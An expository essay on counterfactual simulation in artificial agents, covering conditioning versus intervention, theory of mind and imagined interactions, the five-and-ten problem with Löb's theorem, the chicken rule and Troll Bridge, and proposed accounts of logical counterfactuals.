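# Counterfactual Simulation and Imagined Interactions in Artificial Agents

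## What it means to consider an action one does not take

In research on artificial agents, counterfactual simulation means working out what would happen if something were different. The most common case concerns the agent's own choice. For example, a delivery robot at a junction can go left, past the lifts, or right, through the kitchen. To choose, it needs to estimate how long each route would take and how likely it is that a trolley is in the way. If it goes left, it can check its estimate for that route against the actual trip, but it has no trip against which to check its estimate for the right route. The decision still depended equally on both estimates.

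An agent that chooses between actions has to evaluate at least one that it will not take. It is not obvious what makes such an evaluation right or wrong, or how much of the rest of the world the agent should hold fixed when making it. The same difficulty comes up when the agent imagines another party, since a program that rehearses a negotiation with an absent person also predicts remarks that nobody makes.

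### Policies, models and plans

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability the policy assigns to each available action a, given a task g and the history h of observations and actions so far. A common way to build a policy is to record people doing a job and train a network to predict their next action. Such a network can act without comparing actions or forecasting their consequences.

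Comparing actions requires a world model, meaning anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current state and an action. Zhu uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that its meaning is still unsettled. The narrower sense is the useful one for choosing between actions. A network trained on video to predict the next frame may model corridors well, but if it takes no action as input, it cannot make different predictions for turning left and turning right.

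An agent with a world model can produce rollouts, which are simulated sequences of actions and their predicted results. The agent gives the model a state and an action, gets back a predicted next state, then enters that state with another action, and so on. Planning is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method that Zhu describes, the controller plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, and then plans again from what it now observes. If a robot using this method compares a hundred five-step routes, it simulates five hundred steps for each step it takes.

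Most of those steps are counterfactual. A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something false were true. Specialists in causal inference often use the word more narrowly. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) separates interventions, which concern what will follow from a change, from counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened instead, given what did happen. If the robot arrives late and asks whether the kitchen would have been quicker, its question is counterfactual in this narrower sense, and it can use what it learned on the way, such as how crowded the building was that morning. The wider sense also covers the question the robot faced at the junction.

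### Three readings of "what if I did this?"

The question looks simple and has at least three meanings.

An agent can consider an action it does not take by conditioning on it, which means treating the action as an observed fact and updating its beliefs accordingly, including its beliefs about what caused the action. The agent can also model the action as an intervention, in which case it treats the action as set from outside and updates only its beliefs about the action's effects.

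Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler, an example they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. There are four variables: the time of year T, how long the sprinkler runs D, the amount of rain R, and how slippery the pavement is S. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and these two affect the pavement. The joint probability then splits into four factors:

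p(t, d, r, s) = p(t) × p(d | t) × p(r | t) × p(s | d, r)

Suppose the sprinkler runs for long stretches mainly in dry months. A passer-by who sees it running for a long time can infer that it is probably a dry month and should expect less rain. A farmer who turns the tap herself can't infer this from the running sprinkler. In the notation of causal inference, her action is do(d), and it deletes the factor p(d | t) because the season no longer determines what the sprinkler does. The other three factors are unchanged, so she keeps the season's original probability p(t), whereas the passer-by replaces it with p(t | d). The two can therefore make different forecasts for the pavement even though they use the same model.

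The farmer needs to know the direction of the arrows, which the passer-by can do without. Kaddour and colleagues point out that reversing the arrows, so that slipperiness comes before rain, gives a diagram that encodes exactly the same statistical independencies. The new diagram is just as good for prediction, but it would be useless for deciding when to water.

*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) considers a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. One can ask whether she would have passed if somebody had forced her to attend, or if one had observed her attending. The first question puts the same student, with the same habits, into the classroom. The second allows for her being more diligent in other ways too, as students who attend by choice probably are. Pearl's "ladder of causation" places counterfactuals on a rung above interventions and builds them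 out of interventions. Park and colleagues reject this because people often imagine alternatives in which nobody intervenes. They treat the actual and imagined worlds as two components of one probability space, and the modeller states how much information the two share, from none to all of it. Even without this formalism, the example shows that "if she had attended" is an incomplete question until somebody says how she comes to attend and what carries over into the imagined world.

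The third, stranger reading is the logical counterfactual. Suppose the agent is a fixed program with a fixed input. Its output is then a mathematical fact, like the hundredth digit of pi. If the program outputs "left", asking what would happen if it output "right" assumes something provably false. The student could have gone to the class, at least in the sense that a sensible model gives some probability to her going, but no consistent model has the program returning "right".

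Conditioning cannot evaluate an action that has probability zero, because a conditional probability divides by the probability of its premise and is then undefined. A program that has not finished computing may be uncertain of its own output and can condition on it in the meantime, but that uncertainty only reflects how far the computation has progressed. Intervention avoids the division by zero by overwriting the output and leaving everything else alone. However, if a second copy of the program is running elsewhere on the same input, its output is the same mathematical fact, and the sprinkler diagram does not settle whether that output should change too. Classical logic does not help either, because a premise that contradicts a provable fact implies every statement. As a result, a program that reasons by proof about its own choice can end up taking five dollars instead of ten.

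### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a nearly minimal example of the practical consequences of confusing conditioning with intervention. A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and a frog is in the other. Demonstrators who know which box has the prize open a box, and a model learns from records of what they did and what they found. The records do not include what the demonstrators knew. The model then has to open a box itself.

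In the paper's version the demonstrators never make a mistake. Ortega and colleagues note that the result also holds for fallible ones, and the arithmetic is easier to see with demonstrators who are right 90% of the time. The model has no idea where the prize is. Half of the recorded demonstrators opened box 1 and half opened box 2, so imitating them amounts to picking at random. Say it picks box 1. If it conditions on that pick as it would on a demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

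P(prize in 1 | picked 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

Had it picked box 2, the same sum would have given 0.9 for box 2. Whichever box the model happens to pick, it assigns a 90% probability to having chosen well. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 drop out, because they described how informed people choose and no informed person chose this time:

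P(prize in 1 | do(pick 1)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The second answer is correct because a random pick finds the prize half the time. The two figures are 100% and 50% when the demonstrators are infallible, as they are in the paper. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world because actions were evidence in its training data.

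A round or two of experience may not correct this. Ortega and colleagues also tried a slot-machine problem with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert that the model imitates pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. They ran the model for twenty rounds, three times with conditioning and three times with intervention. With conditioning, the model settled on the best arm in one run, stuck almost from the start to a bad arm that paid out five times in twenty in another, and spent most of its pulls on a different bad arm in the third. With intervention, it explored in all three runs and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

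Six runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain why one of them got stuck. When the imitator conditions on its own pull of an arm, the odds that this arm is the best, against any particular rival, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1, which is six. If the pull then loses, the odds fall by a factor of three. They have still doubled overall, so the imitator becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it and losing. Under intervention, the pull itself doesn't change the odds, and a loss lowers them by a factor of three.

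The remedy is for the agent to update its beliefs using what it observed, including the results of its own actions, but not the probabilities of those actions. In the slot-machine problem, this means the agent draws one hypothesis about the best arm, at random according to its current beliefs, and then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. This procedure was already known as Thompson sampling.

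The second part concerns training, since a network that learns from data has no labelled factors to delete. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the agent predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. After the agent acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalty depends on how much probability the agent had given to the expert's action. The agent's own action is not penalized. Since the agent's actions are unrelated to the hidden location of the prize, the network learns not to treat them as evidence of where it is. The expert has to be available throughout training, because a recording doesn't show what the expert would have done once the agent departs from it. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

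The error does not arise when the model observes everything relevant. If it observes where the prize is, as the demonstrators did, conditioning and intervention give the same result. The error also shrinks towards zero when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical domains. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, avoids it because the mathematics treats an action as an intervention on the environment, not as evidence about it. Systems that predict both actions and observations as items in a single stream, such as language models, are exposed to the error. A language model processes its own earlier sentences in the same form as the user's, so if it has written that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may continue as though someone who had seen the menu had written that.

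The two sums also correspond to two theories of rational choice. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, while an agent following causal decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under an intervention that sets it.

The frog example does not count against the evidential theory, however. An evidential reasoner who knows that its pick was random will use 0.5 in place of the imitator's 0.9 and 0.1, and conditioning will then also give 0.5. The imitator's mistake was to use probabilities that applied to other people. The theories disagree when an agent's actual choice correlates with something the choice does not cause. The usual example is a predictor who has accurately forecast the choice and already acted on the forecast.

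### Imagining somebody else

A predictor of that sort is simulating another agent, which people do all the time. They rely on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions.

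The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor failing to reach some bananas because, for example, they hung from the ceiling or lay outside the cage behind a box. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy blocks from a box before moving it.

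Premack and Woodruff admitted that this result fit several explanations. Sarah might have inferred what the actor wanted and knew. She might instead have recognised the start of a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without thinking about anybody's mind. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would have done there, which they called empathy. They proposed testing this last explanation by changing the actor. Empathy would gain support if Sarah's choices stayed the same, but if they varied with the actor, she could not simply be reporting what she would do.

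Philosophers have since built theories on this contrast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), theory-theory holds that people predict one another using a tacit body of psychological knowledge, while simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in separate papers in 1986, holds that they mostly reuse their own minds. In the entry's example, I can guess a chess opponent's next move by imagining that I have her position and aims, letting my own decision-making run, and attributing the result to her. I then need no general knowledge of how people think.

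Chess programs have long predicted an opponent's replies by searching through them and rating them with their own scoring function, which treats the opponent as a copy of the program. This takes little extra work because the program already has the search and scoring function, but it goes wrong wherever the opponent differs in skill or style of play. A program can instead use a separate model of the opponent, built from her past games for instance. This takes more work, and the model can only be as good as the information used to build it.

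Simulating another person can require a theory of them. Premack and Woodruff noticed that an ape might ask what it would do if it were a three-year-old child, and that answering would require knowing what a three-year-old knows. A simulator that has to adjust its inputs to fit another person needs a theory of how to adjust them. Simulation and theory can also produce the same output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Susan Hurley that an exceptionally well-informed reasoner could use general knowledge to work out exactly the mental image that somebody else forms by reusing their visual system. The two images might be indistinguishable, but only the one formed by reusing the visual system would come from simulation in Hurley's sense. Accurate predictions of people therefore do not show whether an artificial agent has a theory of them, reuses its own decision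 process, or completes sequences it has seen before.

People also simulate whole conversations, which Edwards, Honeycutt and Zagacki (1988) named imagined interactions in *Imagined interaction as an element of social cognition*. In an imagined interaction, a person runs through a conversation in their head with someone they know, usually before the real one, as when an employee rehearses a talk with their boss. They found that these conversations were pleasant about as often as unpleasant and that the self dominated them. Honeycutt, Zagacki and Edwards (1990), in *Imagined Interaction and Interpersonal Communication*, confirmed that the imaginer does more of the talking.

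James Honeycutt, a communication researcher, later developed this into a theory. *The Daily Use of Imagined Interaction Features* (Honeycutt, Vickery and Hatcher, 2014) lists six functions of imagined conversations: rehearsing, relieving tension, continuing an argument between encounters, maintaining a relationship, understanding oneself, and substituting for conversations one cannot have. In the first of two diary studies, 36 students kept records for 79 days and reported rehearsal most often. In the second, the most reported function was relieving tension. These are self-reports by students who received course credit, and some of them labelled their entries in the theory's own terms, so the counts may partly reflect what they had learned to look for.

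Two of the features that Honeycutt and colleagues list are directly relevant to artificial agents. Discrepancy is the difference between what a person imagined and what was later said. Self-dominance is the tendency for the imagined partner to say little. A rehearsal in which the other person hardly speaks may help someone prepare a speech, but it contains few testable predictions about the other person.

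### What to ask of a simulation

Artificial agents that simulate are a mixed lot, and four questions help in comparing them.

Two systems that both "imagine alternatives" can differ completely in what they vary. A simulation may vary the agent's action while holding the world fixed, or it may vary the situation or the mind of another party. It may also vary the output of the agent's own program, which raises the problem of logical counterfactuals.

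Simulations also differ in where they run. A robot may call a physics simulator that engineers wrote, or a learned model inside the agent may produce the rollouts. Sometimes there is no separate model, and any simulating happens in a network's internal activity or in text that a language model writes. Outsiders can inspect a simulator or a text fairly easily, but with a network's internal activity they first have to show that there is a simulation at all.

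It also matters whether the simulation affects the action. An agent can generate a rollout and then ignore it, or generate one only after deciding. The direct test is to alter the simulation and see whether the behaviour changes. Simulation during training can also shape later actions, even if the agent simulates nothing when it chooses. Zhu describes agents that practise on experience simulated by a world model, then act from a policy that no longer consults the model.

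It is often hard to check whether a simulation of an untaken action is accurate. The robot at the junction gets feedback only on the route it takes. In a game or a software simulator, one can restore the starting position and try the other branch, but this is seldom possible elsewhere. Zhu notes that many real situations do not allow a return to identical initial conditions. An imagined conversation can be checked using Honeycutt's discrepancy, but only if the real conversation takes place. No experiment can check a logical counterfactual, because the same program cannot return a different output on the same input.

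## A program that proves facts about its own choice: the five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The agent is a program that can read its own source code, and it chooses by proving theorems about what each choice would yield. If it has enough time to search for proofs, it takes the five-dollar bill.

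In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the problem to explain why it is hard for an agent to reason about a world it is part of. A video game player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, so it is easy to compare two button presses. But an embedded agent's choice is a fact about its environment, and an agent that knows enough about itself can deduce that fact before acting. Demski and Garrabrant care about the case because it involves no unknowns and only two amounts of money to compare, so a method that fails here has a flaw in how it evaluates untaken actions.

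### The agent and its proof

There are two programs, an agent A and a universe U. The universe runs the agent and pays out whatever the agent picked, 5 or 10. Each program can refer to the other's code and to its own, by a standard trick known as quining. The agent reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs output. It searches for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

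(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, so a conditional with a false first part counts as true, whatever its second part is. Even under this rule, one would expect the agent to find no proof that favours the five dollars, since five is less than ten, and to take the ten by default.

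The trouble comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in PA". If PA can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then PA can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because the conditional only says that a PA proof of P would be correct. If P is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

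Let P be the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets five, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof that five pays more than ten, so it returns 5.
2. The universe then pays out 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code of two short programs, and PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
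5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Every statement the agent proves is true. PA also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets ten, which does not contradict P because the agent never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious. The proof gives the ten a low value only because the agent takes the five, which it does because of the proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the proof is valid and a longer search makes it easier to find.

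Checking proofs carefully doesn't help either. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it is valid. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which such agents were meant to make precise.) A malicious proof searcher gives this agent a spurious proof, which passes the check, and the agent acts on it. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

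The agent could avoid the problem by not reasoning about itself. Instead, it could compare the payoffs the universe would give if the agent were replaced by a program that returns 5 or by one that returns 10. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) agrees that this gives the right values when the payoff depends only on the action. He rejects it because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. If a copy of the agent is also choosing somewhere, replacing the agent with another program gives no information about what the copy does.

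### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in designing the agent. It takes the ten by default, and finding a proof can only lead it to take the five, so the argument works as long as the search is long enough. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions yield and take the better action. A proof of P would mislead this agent only if the agent found it before the proof that taking the five yields five and taking the ten yields ten.

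An agent that tries short proofs first finds the genuine proof and takes the ten, but this depends on the universe U being simple. If we replace U with a program that makes the same payments but is much harder to analyse, a genuine proof has to work through all the complications. A spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the ten, so it can end up the shortest.

Benson-Tilsen worked out how the order determines the choice in an idealised case. His agent has an oracle that reports whether any statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "this action leads to this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Its choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the payoff it tries first for that action.

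Suppose the agent first tries to prove a payoff of 5 for the five-dollar bill and 0 for the ten-dollar bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, it would also prove "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", because the premise would be refutable. The agent would then record 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and take the five. PA can therefore prove that if it's provable that the agent won't take the ten, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent won't take the ten. The argument fails if the agent tries 10 first for both bills, because a proof that it won't take the ten would make it record 10 for that bill and take it.

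The spurious argument works only if the agent knows its own search order. Otherwise, the same reasoning could also prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

### Acting against one's own predictions

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that researchers call "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

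As long as PA proves only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof, because finding one would make it false. The clause therefore never takes effect, but it stops the agent from proving in advance that it won't take the ten, and then using that to prove absurd things about the ten. Trying the highest possible payoff first has the same effect without a separate clause. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for his class of agents, this is the only search order that guarantees the best available payoff whatever the true payoffs are.

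He was not happy with the result. The agent avoids a mistake by deliberately limiting what it can know about itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the clause. The rule also works poorly for agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for probabilities over logical statements, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

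### Limits on proof length

A simple cap on proof length doesn't solve the problem, because in a complicated universe a cap low enough to exclude the spurious proof may also exclude the legitimate one.

A better approach is to compare proof lengths. For each action, the agent finds the shortest proof that the action leads to a particular payoff. It then searches all proofs up to that length for one that it won't take the action, and takes the action if it finds one. By the same reasoning as before, if PA is consistent, any such refutation must be longer than the proof the agent used to evaluate the action. The agent therefore can't have reached its estimate by refuting the action and then deriving an arbitrary payoff, because the payoff proof would have to contain the longer refutation.

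This needs only a finite search, and the agent can widen the margin by looking for refutations that are a hundred or more steps longer. It is still a version of the chicken rule and has the same weakness in a problem about a bridge, discussed below.

### Random exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't remove the five-and-ten problem. They are responding to many people's first objection, that no real agent is certain what it will do because it can't be sure about its hardware, even if it knows its source code perfectly. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can go through the same spurious argument within that 95%.

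Even when uncertainty makes the untaken action well defined, the agent's estimate of it can still be silly. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is broken, so bad things probably follow. If that is why it goes left, it has learned nothing about what is on the right. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that such an agent, conditional on taking the best action, would pay a good deal to have somebody reset it.

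With epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε, and it must not be able to predict when this will happen. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly will then sometimes take the ten, get ten dollars, and learn from it.

The agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants somebody who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Stealing occasionally and at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may fail to predict it or may dismiss it as an anomaly. But the agent would not get the job if it had a general disposition to steal.

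The same gap causes a failure in Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone or both boxes. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the forecast was.

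Suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's usual behaviour but not when it will explore. In exploratory rounds, the contents of the second box don't depend on what the agent does, so the agent correctly finds that taking both boxes in those rounds is always worth an extra $1,000. It then learns to take both boxes in ordinary rounds too. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 a round, while an agent that reliably took one box would get $1,000,000.

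Agents that don't explore can fail here too. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, due to Slepnev, that uses two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to some fixed length. The agent searches PA proofs of any length, first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

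The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it to the end. If the predictor forecasts one box, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two boxes, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and proves nothing better, so the agent again takes both. The predictor has a short proof of this and leaves the second box empty. When the two swap proof systems and search limits, the agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does. The agent then takes one box and gets the million.

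The losing agent may be right to take both boxes, since it can't prove that the predictor's proof system is consistent. That would justify the action, but it doesn't explain why the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing and fails to prove that it would yield a million. Both statements have the same false premise, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer one.

### The troll under the bridge

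*Troll Bridge* by Demski presents a problem that defeats the chicken rule, and it credits the mathematical results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and taking a worse path through the stream is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10 to the agent, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge should be safe.

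The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays off the bridge by default. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason inside PA as follows:

1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given its code, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better than −10.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for an action that it really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
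4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and goes through the stream. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent and therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe.

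An agent that reasons with probabilities also chooses wrongly. It follows the version of the chicken rule that takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and otherwise maximises expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion. Crossing safely would gain it 10, so crossing would be worthwhile unless the chance of an explosion were above 99.99999%.

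Demski also considers a learning agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. He says, without giving the proof, that this agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument and stops crossing for good.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what follows from a move before calling it insane. A player who starts from "I would have to be mad to play that" may reject a good move simply because they were going to reject it. I find this a convincing criticism of the agent's counterfactual, though it doesn't show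 which counterfactual should replace it.

Another objection is that the problem is unfair, since a spiteful enough troll can punish any way of thinking. Demski accepts this about some variants. If the troll punishes every random experiment, an agent that learns only by trial and error may never cross, and nobody would blame its reasoning. But that agent does cross if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, whereas the logical agent refuses whatever its initial probabilities are.

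Without something like the chicken rule, an agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs in ordinary problems, but with the rule it fails at the bridge. Comparing proof lengths doesn't solve this, since Eisenstat's problem was a counterexample to that approach.

### Is there a right answer?

The correct evaluation in the five-and-ten problem is obvious from the outside. We can swap one agent for another because we have already split the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent inside the world is not given this split. People disagree about what such an agent should use instead.

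Soares and Fallenstein think that good decisions require a correct theory of logical counterfactuals, and that no satisfactory theory exists yet. Their main argument concerns two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A program that treats its action as an intervention holds the other's action fixed, so it defects. The other program does the same, and each gets 1. The program has compared outcomes in which the two act differently, which is impossible because they are identical. Soares and Fallenstein want a counterfactual that changes the algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. They describe a graph with logical links as well as causal ones, but nobody knew in general how to draw the logical links or how a change should spread along them.

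Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable agent wouldn't find the right decision theory for itself, at least if it starts from causal decision theory. Such an agent would rewrite itself to do well against predictors who study it later, but not against someone who already has a copy of its original code, because nothing it does now can affect that copy. This is their best reason for thinking that people need to work out the right theory before building such an agent.

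Demski doubts that there is a single correct procedure to find. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Probability theory only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, so that, for instance, the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to one. Counterfactual beliefs might also have a few constraints and a lot of freedom.

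Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should agree with its conditional ones, because if they differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss. But if the agent calculates its counterfactuals from its conditional beliefs, the bridge argument works. His solution is to keep the two as separate beliefs that agree in real situations and can differ in hypothetical ones.

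At the bridge, this blocks the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". Suppose the agent has proved Q. Its conditional expectation for crossing is now poor, but its counterfactual expectation can still be 10, so it can cross without PA being inconsistent. The troll then does nothing and the payoff is 10. A proof of Q therefore no longer makes Q true, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove Q. Since the agent never proves Q, its conditional expectation also stays at 10, and the two expectations never actually differ.

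I think this is the most promising answer to the bridge problem, but an agent that can disregard a proof that crossing is bad could also disregard a sound proof that the bridge is mined. Demski wants further constraints that would make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. He said he had not yet constructed a theory that does this.

The researcher Jessica Taylor would drop logical counterfactuals, and she has explored two ways of doing so. One, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Before it acts, the agent is uncertain what it will do and can ask what follows from each possible action. Once it knows its choice, the question no longer applies. This avoids impossible worlds, but it makes it hard for anyone who knows more than the agent did to say whether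 the agent chose well. It also leaves spurious proofs in place, so the agent probably still needs the chicken rule, and the bridge problem returns. Demski objects that Taylor combines two separate ideas. He accepts that counterfactuals are subjective, but he blames the failure on the bridge problem on the idea that an agent should treat a possible action like any new piece of information.

Taylor later came to prefer what she calls policy-dependent source code. On this view, an agent that took the ten would have had a different program. The agent should therefore imagine a world in which its code was different all along, perhaps because its programmers wrote something else. That world contains no contradiction. A proof that the actual code returns 5 doesn't rule it out, because the agent runs different code there. The spurious argument therefore fails, and the agent doesn't need the chicken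 rule.

A critic objected that those worlds might be very different from ours. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. The most likely world in which its code makes it go right might be one where such problems are rare and going right pays 100. The agent would then go right to get a reward that doesn't exist. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a money-maximising program picking the smaller sum with its code unchanged. That seems right to me, but it doesn't show that her alternative leads to good decisions, and she agreed that she hadn't fully worked it out.

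*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent forget part of what it knows about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets that it maximises money and remembers only that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Every value of p is then consistent with what it knows, and it can see that p = 0 pays the most. On this account, the chicken rule is a trick that makes the agent act as though it had forgotten. The proposal handles five-and-ten without exploration, but somebody still has to decide what the agent should forget. When the agent's later choices affect the payoff, forgetting that it maximises money also removes the information it needs to predict those choices. The suggested remedy is to evaluate a whole policy at once.

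### Later results

Some later work addresses Löb's theorem directly. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and it offers two logics that avoid this. That would remove one route to the spurious proof, but an agent that learned its own choice in some other way could still conclude anything about the alternative if it used the ordinary "if" of logic. Löb's theorem can also be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to get programs to cooperate.

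In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions acceptable. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results are progress on self-trust, but they don't settle the five-and-ten problem, and the probabilistic troll shows that probabilities alone don't guarantee sensible counterfactuals.

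*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to a working method for evaluating untaken actions. Game theorists normally assume that when one agent considers a different action, the other agents' policies stay the same. That can be wrong when the policies are related, for instance because the agents run the same code. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit probability distribution over how the agents and environment might depend on one another. Each untaken action then has one definite evaluation, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But the method takes the dependencies as given and doesn't determine which ones an agent should assume.

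## A puzzle-solving network that plans without a built-in model

Working systems far more often choose an action by predicting where each option would lead and comparing the predictions than by proving theorems about themselves. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does this with a world model that it learns from play. It chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of rollouts in which the model predicts the reward at each step and how well the game should go from there. The tree grows fastest along the most promising branches. After a set number of rollouts, MuZero usually plays the move it has explored most. Its engineers wrote the search and made the model a separate part of the program, so anyone can print out the tree to see which actions it considered but didn't take.

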